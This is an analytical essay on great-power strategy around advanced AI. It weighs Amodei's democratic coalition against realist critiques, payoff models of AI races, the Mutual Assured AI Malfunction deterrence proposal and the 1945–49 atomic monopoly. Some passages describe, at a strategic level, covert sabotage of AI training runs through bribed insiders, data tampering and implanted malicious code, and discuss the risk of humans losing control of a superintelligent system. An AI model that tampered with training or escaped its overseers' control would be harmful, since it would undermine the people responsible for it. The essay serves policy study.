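The best-known liberal answer to Waltz is *After Victory* (2001), in which the political scientist G. John Ikenberry studies the postwar settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and the one that followed the Cold War. He argues that a state that has just won such a contest can dominate the others, abandon them, or build an order that they accept. Domination requires constant coercion, so a far-sighted winner offers a bargain instead. It ties itself to rules and institutions that limit how it uses its power, and the weaker states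 agree to take part. They gain some protection against domination and abandonment, and the winner gains an order that may keep serving its interests after its power declines.

Democracy matters here because weaker states have to believe the offer. Democracies make policy in public, so foreign governments can anticipate it and lobby legislators and officials. A commitment that has passed through a legislature is also harder to reverse quietly. Ikenberry thinks this helps explain why the settlement of 1945 went much further than that of 1815, when most of the parties were monarchies. Amodei's coalition looks like a similar bargain, offering chips, medicines and protection.

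But the bargain gives the leader a reason for restraint only if it expects its advantage to fade and needs the others' cooperation. Amodei hopes for a durable advantage, and he thinks AI may improve itself so quickly that nobody can catch the leader. A country that believed this would see little reason to give up freedom now for influence later. If machines could also do its work and fight its wars, it would need much less from its partners.

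Another difficulty is that Amodei's June essay describes a coalition of sovereign states, with each nation "retaining full authority over its own affairs". That will reassure small countries that fear orders from Washington, but it also leaves Washington's own authority intact. In Ikenberry's account, the leading state makes itself acceptable by giving up some of its authority. A coalition on Amodei's terms could do little to coordinate its strongest member's policy unless that member agreed.

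Realists doubt that institutions constrained the leading state even after 1945. In a 2001 review of Ikenberry's book, Randall Schweller argued that the Soviet threat was responsible for most of what Ikenberry credits to institutions. Waltz made his case with NATO, which he had expected to fade after the Soviet collapse. When it grew instead, he said that strong states create and maintain institutions to serve their own interests, sometimes mistakenly. This answer is weak because he could have said the same if NATO had died. Liberals can fairly point out that its members still wanted to belong, and that countries were still joining more than thirty years after the threat that led to its creation had disappeared.

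In 2003 France and Germany, both members of NATO, opposed the invasion of Iraq, but their membership did not stop the United States from going ahead. They did not leave the alliance or arm against America. Ikenberry's theory explains well why allies were not alarmed enough to balance against the United States, but the war is poor evidence that the institutions controlled what the leader did to a country outside them.

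Waltz accepted that democracies are at peace with each other. This supports Amodei's coalition, because its members would probably not attack one another. But Waltz thought democratic conviction sometimes made wars against undemocratic governments more likely. Citizens of democracies tend to think their own country is good because it is democratic, whatever it does, and that undemocratic countries are bad, whatever they do. He cited Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War, who held that the United States could not be secure until the whole international environment was ideologically safe. Amodei raises a similar idea without quite adopting it, that autocracy may be a form of government people cannot accept once powerful AI exists. A coalition that came to believe this would have no obvious point at which to stop opposing autocracies.

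It is not always clear which countries count as democracies. Waltz pointed out that Germany in 1914 had wide male suffrage, honest elections and a legislature with power over spending. Once the war began, its enemies decided that it was not the right kind of democracy. In Amodei's coalition, somebody would have to judge whether each member still met the standards on surveillance and repression. The other members could plausibly expel a small country that failed, but it is hard to imagine them expelling the United States, which would take most of the coalition's AI with it.

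### Who would check the strongest member

The other members would have some leverage because the United States needs them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) argues that no single democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a coalition could pool its land, electricity, capital and supply chains. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. Either could seriously harm American AI companies by refusing to supply them.

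Hosting data centres gives an ally limited leverage, because a host country is fairly easy to replace. Carnegie's financial model finds that computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, accounts for most of the capital cost of a data centre, so differences in land and labour costs matter little. Control over chips gives an ally more leverage, but Amodei asks members to share chips and equipment freely with one another. An ally that threatened to withhold them would be breaking the coalition's central rule.

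Other countries will not create a counterweight by spending more on AI either. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the reported Chinese figure. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. The paper concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match American spending dollar for dollar. China is the only other country that might, and the entente is meant to prevent China from becoming a counterweight.

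The allies' leverage would also probably be greatest before the coalition won and shrink afterwards. Amodei believes that export controls can delay China for only a few years, because China will eventually build its own chips. The United States would have the best AI in the world and a better starting position than China, so it could presumably learn to do without its allied suppliers too. In June Amodei compared a country facing a rival three years ahead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and the comparison applies equally to an ally three years behind the United States.

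Waltz observed that winning coalitions break up after victory, and that they do so more surely the more decisive the victory. The history mostly supports him. In January 1815, with Napoleon in exile on Elba and the peace still under negotiation, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with defeated France against their allies Russia and Prussia. After the First World War, the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, the United States never ratified its promise to defend France, and Britain and France soon quarrelled over German reparations. The alliance that beat Hitler split into hostile camps within about three years of its victory. Amodei calls his proposed coalition an entente, but the entente of 1907 joined Britain and France to tsarist Russia, an autocracy, to balance against a Germany whose strength worried all three. Amodei's coalition would include the strongest power in the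 world.

NATO survived the Cold War, so a coalition can outlast its purpose, at least when its strongest member wants it to. When the earlier coalitions broke up, the former partners checked one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after 1945. But if one member held nearly all of the advantage after a decisive victory in AI, its partners would have no comparable power to turn to, and a break-up would leave the strongest member unchecked. Fiammenghi's reasoning about cheating also applies to the coalition's internal bargain, since the leader will keep sharing only while it has something to fear from its partners.

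Amodei's plan could answer part of this objection by giving the allies real power early on. They might hold some of the advanced computing capacity on their own soil and under their own control, or have a veto over certain military uses. He proposes that the coalition ensure it has enough classified computing and AI-driven drone production for its common defence, but he does not say who would control them. Allies that help pay for a data centre gain no bargaining power from it if one government commands it.

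### Constitutional limits under superintelligence

If other countries cannot check the leader, its own constitution has to. In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political theorist Daniel Deudney traced a long republican tradition of thinkers who feared unchecked rule inside a country as much as anarchy outside it. In his account, the early American union was an attempt to avoid both. The states kept their own militias and much of their authority, and the union kept them from fighting each other. These restraints depended partly on physical facts, such as who held the weapons. In *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), Deudney and Singh consider whether constitutional limits would survive superintelligence.

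Amodei's essays give two reasons to think democracies might not stay democratic. Governments have always needed people to carry out repression, and people sometimes refuse, but an automated army would include no one who could refuse. Amodei also argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population, so citizens lose their leverage if AI can do the work instead. Neither safeguard is written into any constitution, so a country could lose both without changing its laws.

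Amodei's June 2026 proposals try to replace the lost safeguards with deliberate ones. Fully autonomous weapons would be subject to court orders, legislation and accountable human commanders, and a court or legal panel might hold an "off switch". He would ban their domestic use and stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI used against them.

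These are sensible ideas, and some could become law whatever happens between countries, but almost all of them protect Americans. Only the rule on autonomous weapons would extend to foreigners, and American courts have generally declined to decide whether a war is lawful. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections and can seldom sue over what the United States does abroad. If the checks at home hold perfectly, American policy will follow what American voters want, which may be the shifting policy that Waltz feared. If they fail, foreigners will face a government that no longer answers even to its own citizens. Recent US policy gives some evidence of how well American checks have worked in practice.

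### Two kinds of critic

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), calls the entente a delusion, mostly because of the risk of losing control of AI, a concern unrelated to Waltz. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose badly as soon as either reaches the finish line. He thinks the race to artificial general intelligence is a suicide race because people will probably learn to build it before they learn to control it. In his view, most work on making models safe trains them not to say harmful things, which is different from training them not to want harmful things. He would rather build AI tools that people can control, and hold back anything more general until its makers can give quantitative guarantees of safety, as regulators already require for jet engines and nuclear reactors.

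Tegmark argues that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. This part of his argument resembles the security dilemma. He offers little evidence for this prediction, and supporters of the entente reply that China would race anyway. The rest of his case would hold even if the whole world fully trusted the United States, because an AI that nobody controls is dangerous whoever built it.

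If researchers solved the control problem, Tegmark's main objection would disappear, but Waltz's would become more pressing, because an obedient superintelligence is a much better instrument of power than an unreliable one.

A reader commenting under Tegmark's essay suggested that the real disagreement with Amodei is over which is worse and more likely, losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises the chance of losing control from 10 to 20 per cent and lowers the chance of permanent domination by an autocracy from 30 to 15 per cent. Racing is then worthwhile if domination by an autocracy is at least two-thirds as bad as losing control. But this comparison leaves out domination by the winning democracy. Suppose that this happens in the 15 per cent of cases where racing prevents domination by an autocracy, and that it is on average a third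 as bad. The benefit is then equivalent to cutting the chance of domination by an autocracy by only 10 points, so racing is worthwhile only if domination by an autocracy is at least as bad as losing control. Neither Tegmark nor Amodei gives a figure for domination by the winning democracy.

The left-wing magazine Current Affairs offers a critique closer to realism. Its article *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei's January essay, argues that he confuses autocratic states with aggressive ones. A government that represses its own people does not necessarily threaten other countries, and Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Communist Party's AI. The article compares American and Chinese conduct abroad, citing Vietnam, American-backed coups and the wars after 2001, and concludes that the United States has been more dangerous.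 It also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, and warns that two armed blocs could turn a small crisis into a world war, as in 1914.

The distinction between how a state governs at home and how it behaves abroad is a good one. Waltz would have recognized it, since he did not think you could predict much about a state's behaviour abroad from its internal virtues. It also exposes a gap in Amodei's argument, which moves quickly from China's surveillance of its own citizens to the prospect that China will conquer other countries.

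But Current Affairs departs from Waltz when it calls China a far more rational and trustworthy actor than the United States, because this replaces one judgement of national character with another. China has behaved more cautiously than the United States partly because, for most of the period in question, it was much weaker. Its record under those constraints is weak evidence of how it would behave with a decisive lead, which is the power-shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. A realist would not want either country to have such a lead.

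### The danger of an autocracy leading

Amodei's strongest reply accepts much of this. He can grant that a dominant democracy might be unsafe and still argue that a dominant autocracy would be worse and that one of them is likely to dominate. He thinks dominance is likely because a lead in AI may compound, as the dominance doctrine holds. Defences against AI-driven drones or cyberattacks would require comparably powerful AI, and he compares a country without it to mice at war with humans. If he is right about the technology, a country that refuses to seek the lead leaves it to someone else, and it would be better held by a country with elections and a free press.

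Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei also doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a country with powerful AI. He adds that such a country might manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. Even if the weapons survived, it might conquer through surveillance and propaganda, with no single moment that justified a nuclear reply. Or it might attack with drones and bet that the victim would not start a nuclear war over them. This last point is stronger than the technical ones because it does not require anyone to destroy an arsenal, and limited aggression below the nuclear threshold has happened many times.

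Amodei is not satisfied with a balance of power either. Several AI powers might keep each other in check while each permanently repressed its own population, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Waltz's theory does not address this problem, because it concerns the safety of states from one another. If what matters is the people living under a government, a stable balance among tyrannies is a terrible result, and Amodei is right that realists can be too comfortable with it. But this is a moral argument for wanting China to change, and it gives the coalition an aim beyond its own defence.

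The reply is most persuasive if the runaway lead is real and nobody can agree to forgo it. Amodei's January essay treated such an agreement as impossible, but his call in September for global cooperation suggests that he has become less sure. An official in Beijing who believed the comparison with mice would conclude that China must not let the democracies gain that lead first, however good their constitutions. Amodei's essays offer that official no protection except to join the coalition on its terms.

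## Whether rivals would attack or sabotage first

A Chinese leader who believed Amodei's comparison of mice and humans could try to wreck the American lead while it was still incomplete, rather than race or surrender. This is the strongest form of the alarm objection. Ordinary balancing may come too late to stop a country that needs only a few years of advantage, but sabotage might take weeks and would not require matching that country's spending.

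### What follows from the racers' own assumptions

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Anyone who rejects either assumption has little reason to race, so they work out what a race would be like if both were true. The title alludes to proposals for a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a programme for AGI.

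The earliest danger is war. If superintelligence would cancel China's nuclear deterrent, a rational Chinese government has to treat an American project to build it as a threat to its survival. All-out war with the United States would also threaten its survival, so it would look for a more limited attack, such as a cyberattack, conventional missile strikes on data centres or chip factories, or conceivably a tactical nuclear weapon. It would have to act before the project succeeded, since by assumption nothing could deter the United States afterwards. Katzke and Futerman cite war-gaming of an AI race in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about governments, because players in a game do not risk their own cities, but it shows how readily people in that position think of attacking.

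They consider three ways in which the United States might race without much risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to beat. The project might stay secret, but satellites can see data centres, and spies can follow energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might leave the American project alone because it thinks its own chance of winning is good enough. In that case the two countries would be almost level, and the safety margin Aschenbrenner wants would not exist.

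The last possibility is also awkward for Amodei. Denying chips to China makes a Chinese victory less likely, as intended, but it also removes one of China's reasons for leaving American data centres alone.

Katzke and Futerman also pose a dilemma about spying. If China can steal American research, it keeps pace and the United States never gains a lead. If it cannot, it has more reason to attack. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and moving everything to one guarded site to prevent leaks would give an attacker a single target. But theft may not be enough to keep pace. IAPS notes in its analysis of deterrence that China might not be competitive even with the same models because it has fewer chips. Its government would then know how far behind it was and be unable to catch up, which seems the worst combination for peace.

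If the United States got through this period without a war, it could still lose control of the system it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is in general, but they argue that the racers' assumption makes it more likely and more harmful. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's. A decisive lead also requires capabilities to improve too fast for any rival to keep up, which leaves less time to work out how to control them. Racing makes this worse by taking people and computing power away from safety work.

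If the Americans did keep control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as the country had over China, and a coup would become far easier. This is the founders' worry about unchecked power, and a race makes it harder to address because the project would have to be quick and secret. Amodei's proposed court orders and off switches would need legislation and public argument, and a racing government has little patience for either.

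The argument about war is weakest on timing. A decisive lead needs a sudden leap, which gives rivals little warning. If progress is slow enough for everyone to see the result coming, rivals can catch up, and the lead may never be decisive. Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS analysis, thinks a transition lasting months or years falls between these extremes and would probably leave China time to notice and respond. An attack is therefore most likely against a project that is visible long in advance and whose big gains are expected at the end. Aschenbrenner's plan, with its enormous data centres and intelligence explosion, fits that description well.

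### Which game the rivals are playing

Supporters of racing can accept all these dangers and still argue that restraint is hopeless, because each side will race whatever the other does. This would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would do better if both cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, identifies this as the structure of Aschenbrenner's argument and rejects it. Katzke and Futerman also reject it, because they think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would.

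A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. The numbers are the values one country puts on the four possible outcomes, and the other country's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other country restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only if p is greater than 2/3. Even a country that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome should therefore race if it sees only a 60 per cent chance that its rival will hold back.

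If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. This is greater than 4p, the value of not racing, for every possible p, so the country races even when it is certain that the other will not. Two such countries end up with 2 each when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and better information would not get them out of it, because racing is the better choice whatever the other country does.

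Much depends on whether a government would rather win alone than have nobody race, and its rivals have to guess which it prefers. Suppose China has the first set of values but is not sure which set the United States has. If it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Americans value racing alone at 5, it cannot put the chance of American restraint above two-thirds, and it should race. Published calls for American dominance can therefore make rivals more likely to race even if Washington never adopts them, because they are evidence of what Americans want.

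Katzke and Futerman assume that the benefits of mutual restraint are much larger. They assign a payoff of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a race between both sides and 0 to restraint while the other side races. (Their printed table seems to reverse the two payoffs for when only one side races, but their argument requires this order.) With these payoffs, restraint is best whenever the chance that the other side also shows restraint exceeds one in nine, so even poor inspections would be enough.

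The same paper gives a much less encouraging example, in which an American government sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. The government considers a Chinese superintelligence no better than losing control. If it cares only about survival, it will build, and it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The examples differ so much because this one counts only one of the three dangers of winning. The more dangerous a state thinks its own victory would be, the less trust in its rival it needs before holding back.

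In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive a condition that separates the two games. Each of two countries chooses between a steady pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One country will build AGI first and receive A, and the other will receive a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophes such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or conflict between great powers.

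A country that accelerates while the other keeps to a steady pace raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c, the harm from catastrophe. If the gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same structure as the trust dilemma. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is a mutual race, because a country whose rival is already racing loses c either way and does better by racing too. For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, the gain from accelerating is 18. Governments that put c at 10 will race, while governments that put it at 25 could stably hold back.

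Which game the governments are in depends on whether they judge the advantage of being first to be greater than the danger of hurrying. The prospect of decisive superiority increases both. It widens the gap between A and B, because the country that comes second may lose its independence, and this favours the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that it also raises c. People can reasonably conclude that racing is best if they think that AI will be easy to control and that China will not attack, but not if they expect war or loss of control. Experts are divided on both questions, so the two governments may disagree about which game they are in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes they agree.

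Their model also has a version with many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. While AGI seems far off, countries care mostly about the ordinary returns from AI. Each can then deter the other from cheating by threatening to race permanently, provided that both earn more in the meantime at a steady pace than in a race. As AGI comes to seem closer, the prize matters more and less time remains to punish cheating. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain at about the time the temptation to attack is strongest. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) offers a more hopeful extension, in which the dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation accumulate and could make cooperation possible.

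In none of these payoff tables can a country sabotage its rival's project as a separate move. In the invented game where racing alone is worth 5, if the country that held back can disable the racer's project with probability q, leaving the racer with 1, racing alone is worth 5 − 4q on average. That is less than 4, the payoff for mutual restraint, if q is greater than one quarter. Even a moderate chance of successful sabotage would therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. It would also make restraint less risky, because a country that held back might be able to stop a rival that cheated.

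### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base the strategy in their March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, on this possibility. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers and worked for the American military. They argue that the great powers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a term they modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance has to expect its rivals to disable the project before it is complete.

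Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly target a plan much like Aschenbrenner's. They picture an American compound in the desert, packed with chips, easy to see from space, and staffed by top researchers, many of whom would inevitably be Chinese nationals. Supporters of the plan would have to assume that China would wait for the winner's orders, or for the disaster that would follow if the Americans lost control. The three think it would not wait. The possibility of disaster gives China a reason to act even if it completely trusts American intentions. Waltz expected other states to fear what a dominant power might choose to do, but in this case they would also fear its mistakes.

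Rivals could disrupt an AI project by methods that range from mild to drastic. Spies could read a lab's messages, insiders bribed or blackmailed by a foreign service could tamper with data, and hackers could quietly spoil a training run. Rivals could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that anyone would need the missiles. They also think that even a determined frontrunner could not protect itself. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into hundreds of billions of dollars. The site would be hard to cool and harder to enlarge, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

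Sabotage is a way of balancing against a stronger power by weakening it, rather than by growing or forming alliances as states do in Waltz's theory. One determined government can do this alone, so the difficulty of organizing coalitions, which Wohlforth thought protected a dominant state, matters much less. Delaney suggests that Russia might have more reason to attack than China does, because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

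Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't have to act unless someone attacks. To carry out its threat under MAIM, a government has to strike first, in peacetime, at work that is lawful and largely commercial. MAIM therefore depends on leaders being willing to launch a preventive attack that could lead to war.

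Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that the arrangement would need upkeep. Governments would have to make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, put data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from an everyday service. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope fear of sabotage would push states towards verification.

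Delaney argues that a government that wanted MAIM to work would stop short of the strongest cybersecurity for its own labs, so that rivals could see what they were doing and intervene without missiles. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants the labs tightly secured. Delaney's point creates some difficulty for *Superintelligence Strategy*, which also calls for strong protection of AI models against terrorists and rogue states. Labs would have to keep out criminals and North Korea while remaining fairly open to Chinese intelligence, and it is not obvious how they could do both.

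### Whether the threat would work

Critics replied within months. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote a commentary on stability in the competition for AI advantage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, set out changes that the proposal would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Delaney argued that mutual sabotage of AI probably would not work. Delaney later drew on criticism from RAND, IAPS and MIRI, and on a reply from Hendrycks's side, for his IAPS analysis, which reduces the claim to three premises and gives his confidence in each:

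1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If so, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

He treats the premises as largely independent and multiplies their probabilities to get about 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but breaking up the argument shows where each criticism applies.

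Against the first premise, he mentions that doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in America. If the doubters are wrong, China may not be paying attention when the breakthrough comes. Spying would be of limited help, because it is much easier to learn how far a project has got than to predict what an unprecedented technology will do.

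The second premise faces more objections, and the lack of clear red lines seems to me the most serious. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, without giving China an obvious reason to attack on any particular day. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if it knew that nothing would happen. Small acts of Chinese sabotage could also show the Americans roughly where the line is.

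This answer has a problem when the sabotage is covert. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour covert methods because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may not realize it was attacked. But sabotage that the victim mistakes for a software bug may slow a project and cannot deter anyone. To deter, the attacker has to reveal itself and risk retaliation. Data centres also serve the ordinary economy and the armed forces, so an attack on them may look more aggressive than China intended. If the United States had publicly promised a harsh response, China might decide not to attack.

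China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American leaders may assume it is bluffing again. The United States could also continue after an attack by moving its AI training to hardened sites or spreading it over many places. Delaney replies that chips are currently very concentrated and that dispersing them would take time and so shrink the American lead. He adds that China might insert malicious code into American systems, or merely claim to have done so. If the Americans could no longer trust their own AI in military use, they would have trouble turning it into a decisive advantage.

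Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that probably destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Iran soon replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before, so the worm only delayed the program. How much a delay helps a rival depends on the size of the lead. A six-month delay would erase a lead of a few months but leave most of the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants. A rival facing a two-year lead would have to attack repeatedly, and its target would be on guard after the first attack.

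Delaney's final figure of 25 per cent is the chance that a delay of at least six months occurs and the United States then gives way. His second premise already includes the delay, so by his own numbers the chance of such a delay is 42 per cent. That leaves a 17 per cent chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. This is the worst outcome, because it could easily lead to a war between nuclear powers. For the alarm objection, it is a case where the bid provokes resistance that may not defeat it. Delaney also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back, so the premises are not really independent.

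Delaney is confident in the third premise because he expects that a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons and that the United States would very much want to avoid a major war. He adds that a negotiated slowdown could make it easier for Washington to back down. A China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American ones, and Washington could describe the result as a safety measure, but sabotaging American labs while racing ahead itself would provoke a much angrier response. This is sensible, and it means that MAIM would work best for a country that was not seeking superiority itself.

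Some critics would rather protect AI projects than leave them exposed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and focus on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course the race takes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, also favours resilience, and would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience could discourage attacks, since rivals have little reason to launch one they expect to fail. But it takes years to build, and meanwhile a frightened rival can see its chance to attack closing. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that even rumours of fortified data centres could cause alarm.

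### When a preventive attack is likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Burdette and Demelash, is RAND's most direct study of the question. RAND later published it as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Burdette and Demelash examine whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival, and set out the variables that make this more or less likely. The likelihood depends crucially on what leaders believe. Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarizes the answer as "yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

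Whether China attacks could depend on how likely its leaders think the American bid is to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American domination would be a loss of 100 for China and a nuclear war a loss of 200. If Chinese leaders give the bid a 30 per cent chance of success, their expected loss from waiting is 30. An attack that halves that chance but brings a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war has an expected loss of 15 plus 20, or 35, so they wait. If they come to give the bid a 60 per cent chance, the expected loss is 60 from waiting and 30 plus 20, or 50, from attacking, so they attack. Their decision changes because of their beliefs about AI, although war is no less harmful and an attack no more likely to succeed.

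Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give reasons both for and against expecting a preventive war. Their first reason for doubt is that superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They also doubt that China is currently trying to beat the United States to it. But leaders' opinions could change fast, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become especially likely if a rival's leading systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. American leaders already talk as if everything were at stake. The paper quotes Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

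Clark points out that if leaders who understand powerful AI are more likely to go to war over it, then explaining it to them may make war more likely. The alternative is to say little and hope that AI turns out to be stabilizing. Rendall and colleagues see the same trade-off, since complacency reduces the risk of preventive war but also leads governments to neglect the risk of losing control. Keeping leaders ignorant seems unwise to me, because they will find out eventually, perhaps in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when they would have the least time to think.

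Rivals might also hold back because an attack could fail. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement over whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. Missiles might do better, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. As a counterexample, Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. The crisis shows how much a great power will risk, but the comparison is imperfect. Kennedy had photographs of weapons that anyone could recognize, while a Chinese leader would have pictures of a warehouse full of computers. Kennedy also began with a blockade and ended with a bargain.

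History is fairly reassuring about open attacks between nuclear powers. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. American talk of preventive war against the Soviet Union in the 1940s did not lead to an attack either. Governments have attacked programmes whose owners could do little in return, whereas the United States could plainly retaliate. But the record is much less reassuring about covert sabotage, which is cheaper and easier to deny.

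Rendall and colleagues also describe how a war might begin without anyone calmly deciding that it was worth fighting. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are unreliable, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win. One of them may enter a crisis without knowing that the other has already broken into its systems, and so overestimate its own strength. The covert sabotage that makes MAIM seem relatively safe would then make the crisis more dangerous. Fear of a disarming strike could also make both sides quick to fire, even if the fear was unfounded.

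China claims Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis there becomes a war. This seems to me the most plausible route to an open attack on American AI. Delaney notes that strikes on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over the island. Chinese leaders would already be at war with a nuclear power, so they would no longer have to decide whether AI was worth starting one.

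## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Nobody has yet held a decisive lead in AI, so claims about how the leader and its rivals would behave are partly guesswork. The closest thing to a completed test is the American atomic monopoly, which lasted from July 1945, when the United States first exploded an atomic bomb, to August 1949, when the Soviet Union did. During those four years a democracy was the only country with a revolutionary weapon, and historians have since read many of the records on both sides.

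The American atomic monopoly provides only qualified evidence about the conduct and alarm objections, mainly because it was weaker than it sounds. The United States did not use the bomb to dominate anyone after Japan surrendered, which appears to count against the conduct objection. The Soviet Union rushed to build its own bomb, which appears to support the alarm objection.

### A monopoly of a few bombs

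The US Department of Energy (1993) declassified the size of the early stockpile. Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in a standard collection of American statistics, gives higher figures, but the Department's figures come from government records, and its yearly totals match the numbers of bombs built and retired.

| Year | US bombs, Department of Energy | US bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
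| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Few Americans knew these numbers at the time. In a 1949 speech recounted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Stalin knew the Americans had only a handful, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of the historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet project. His source was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for him inside the American project.

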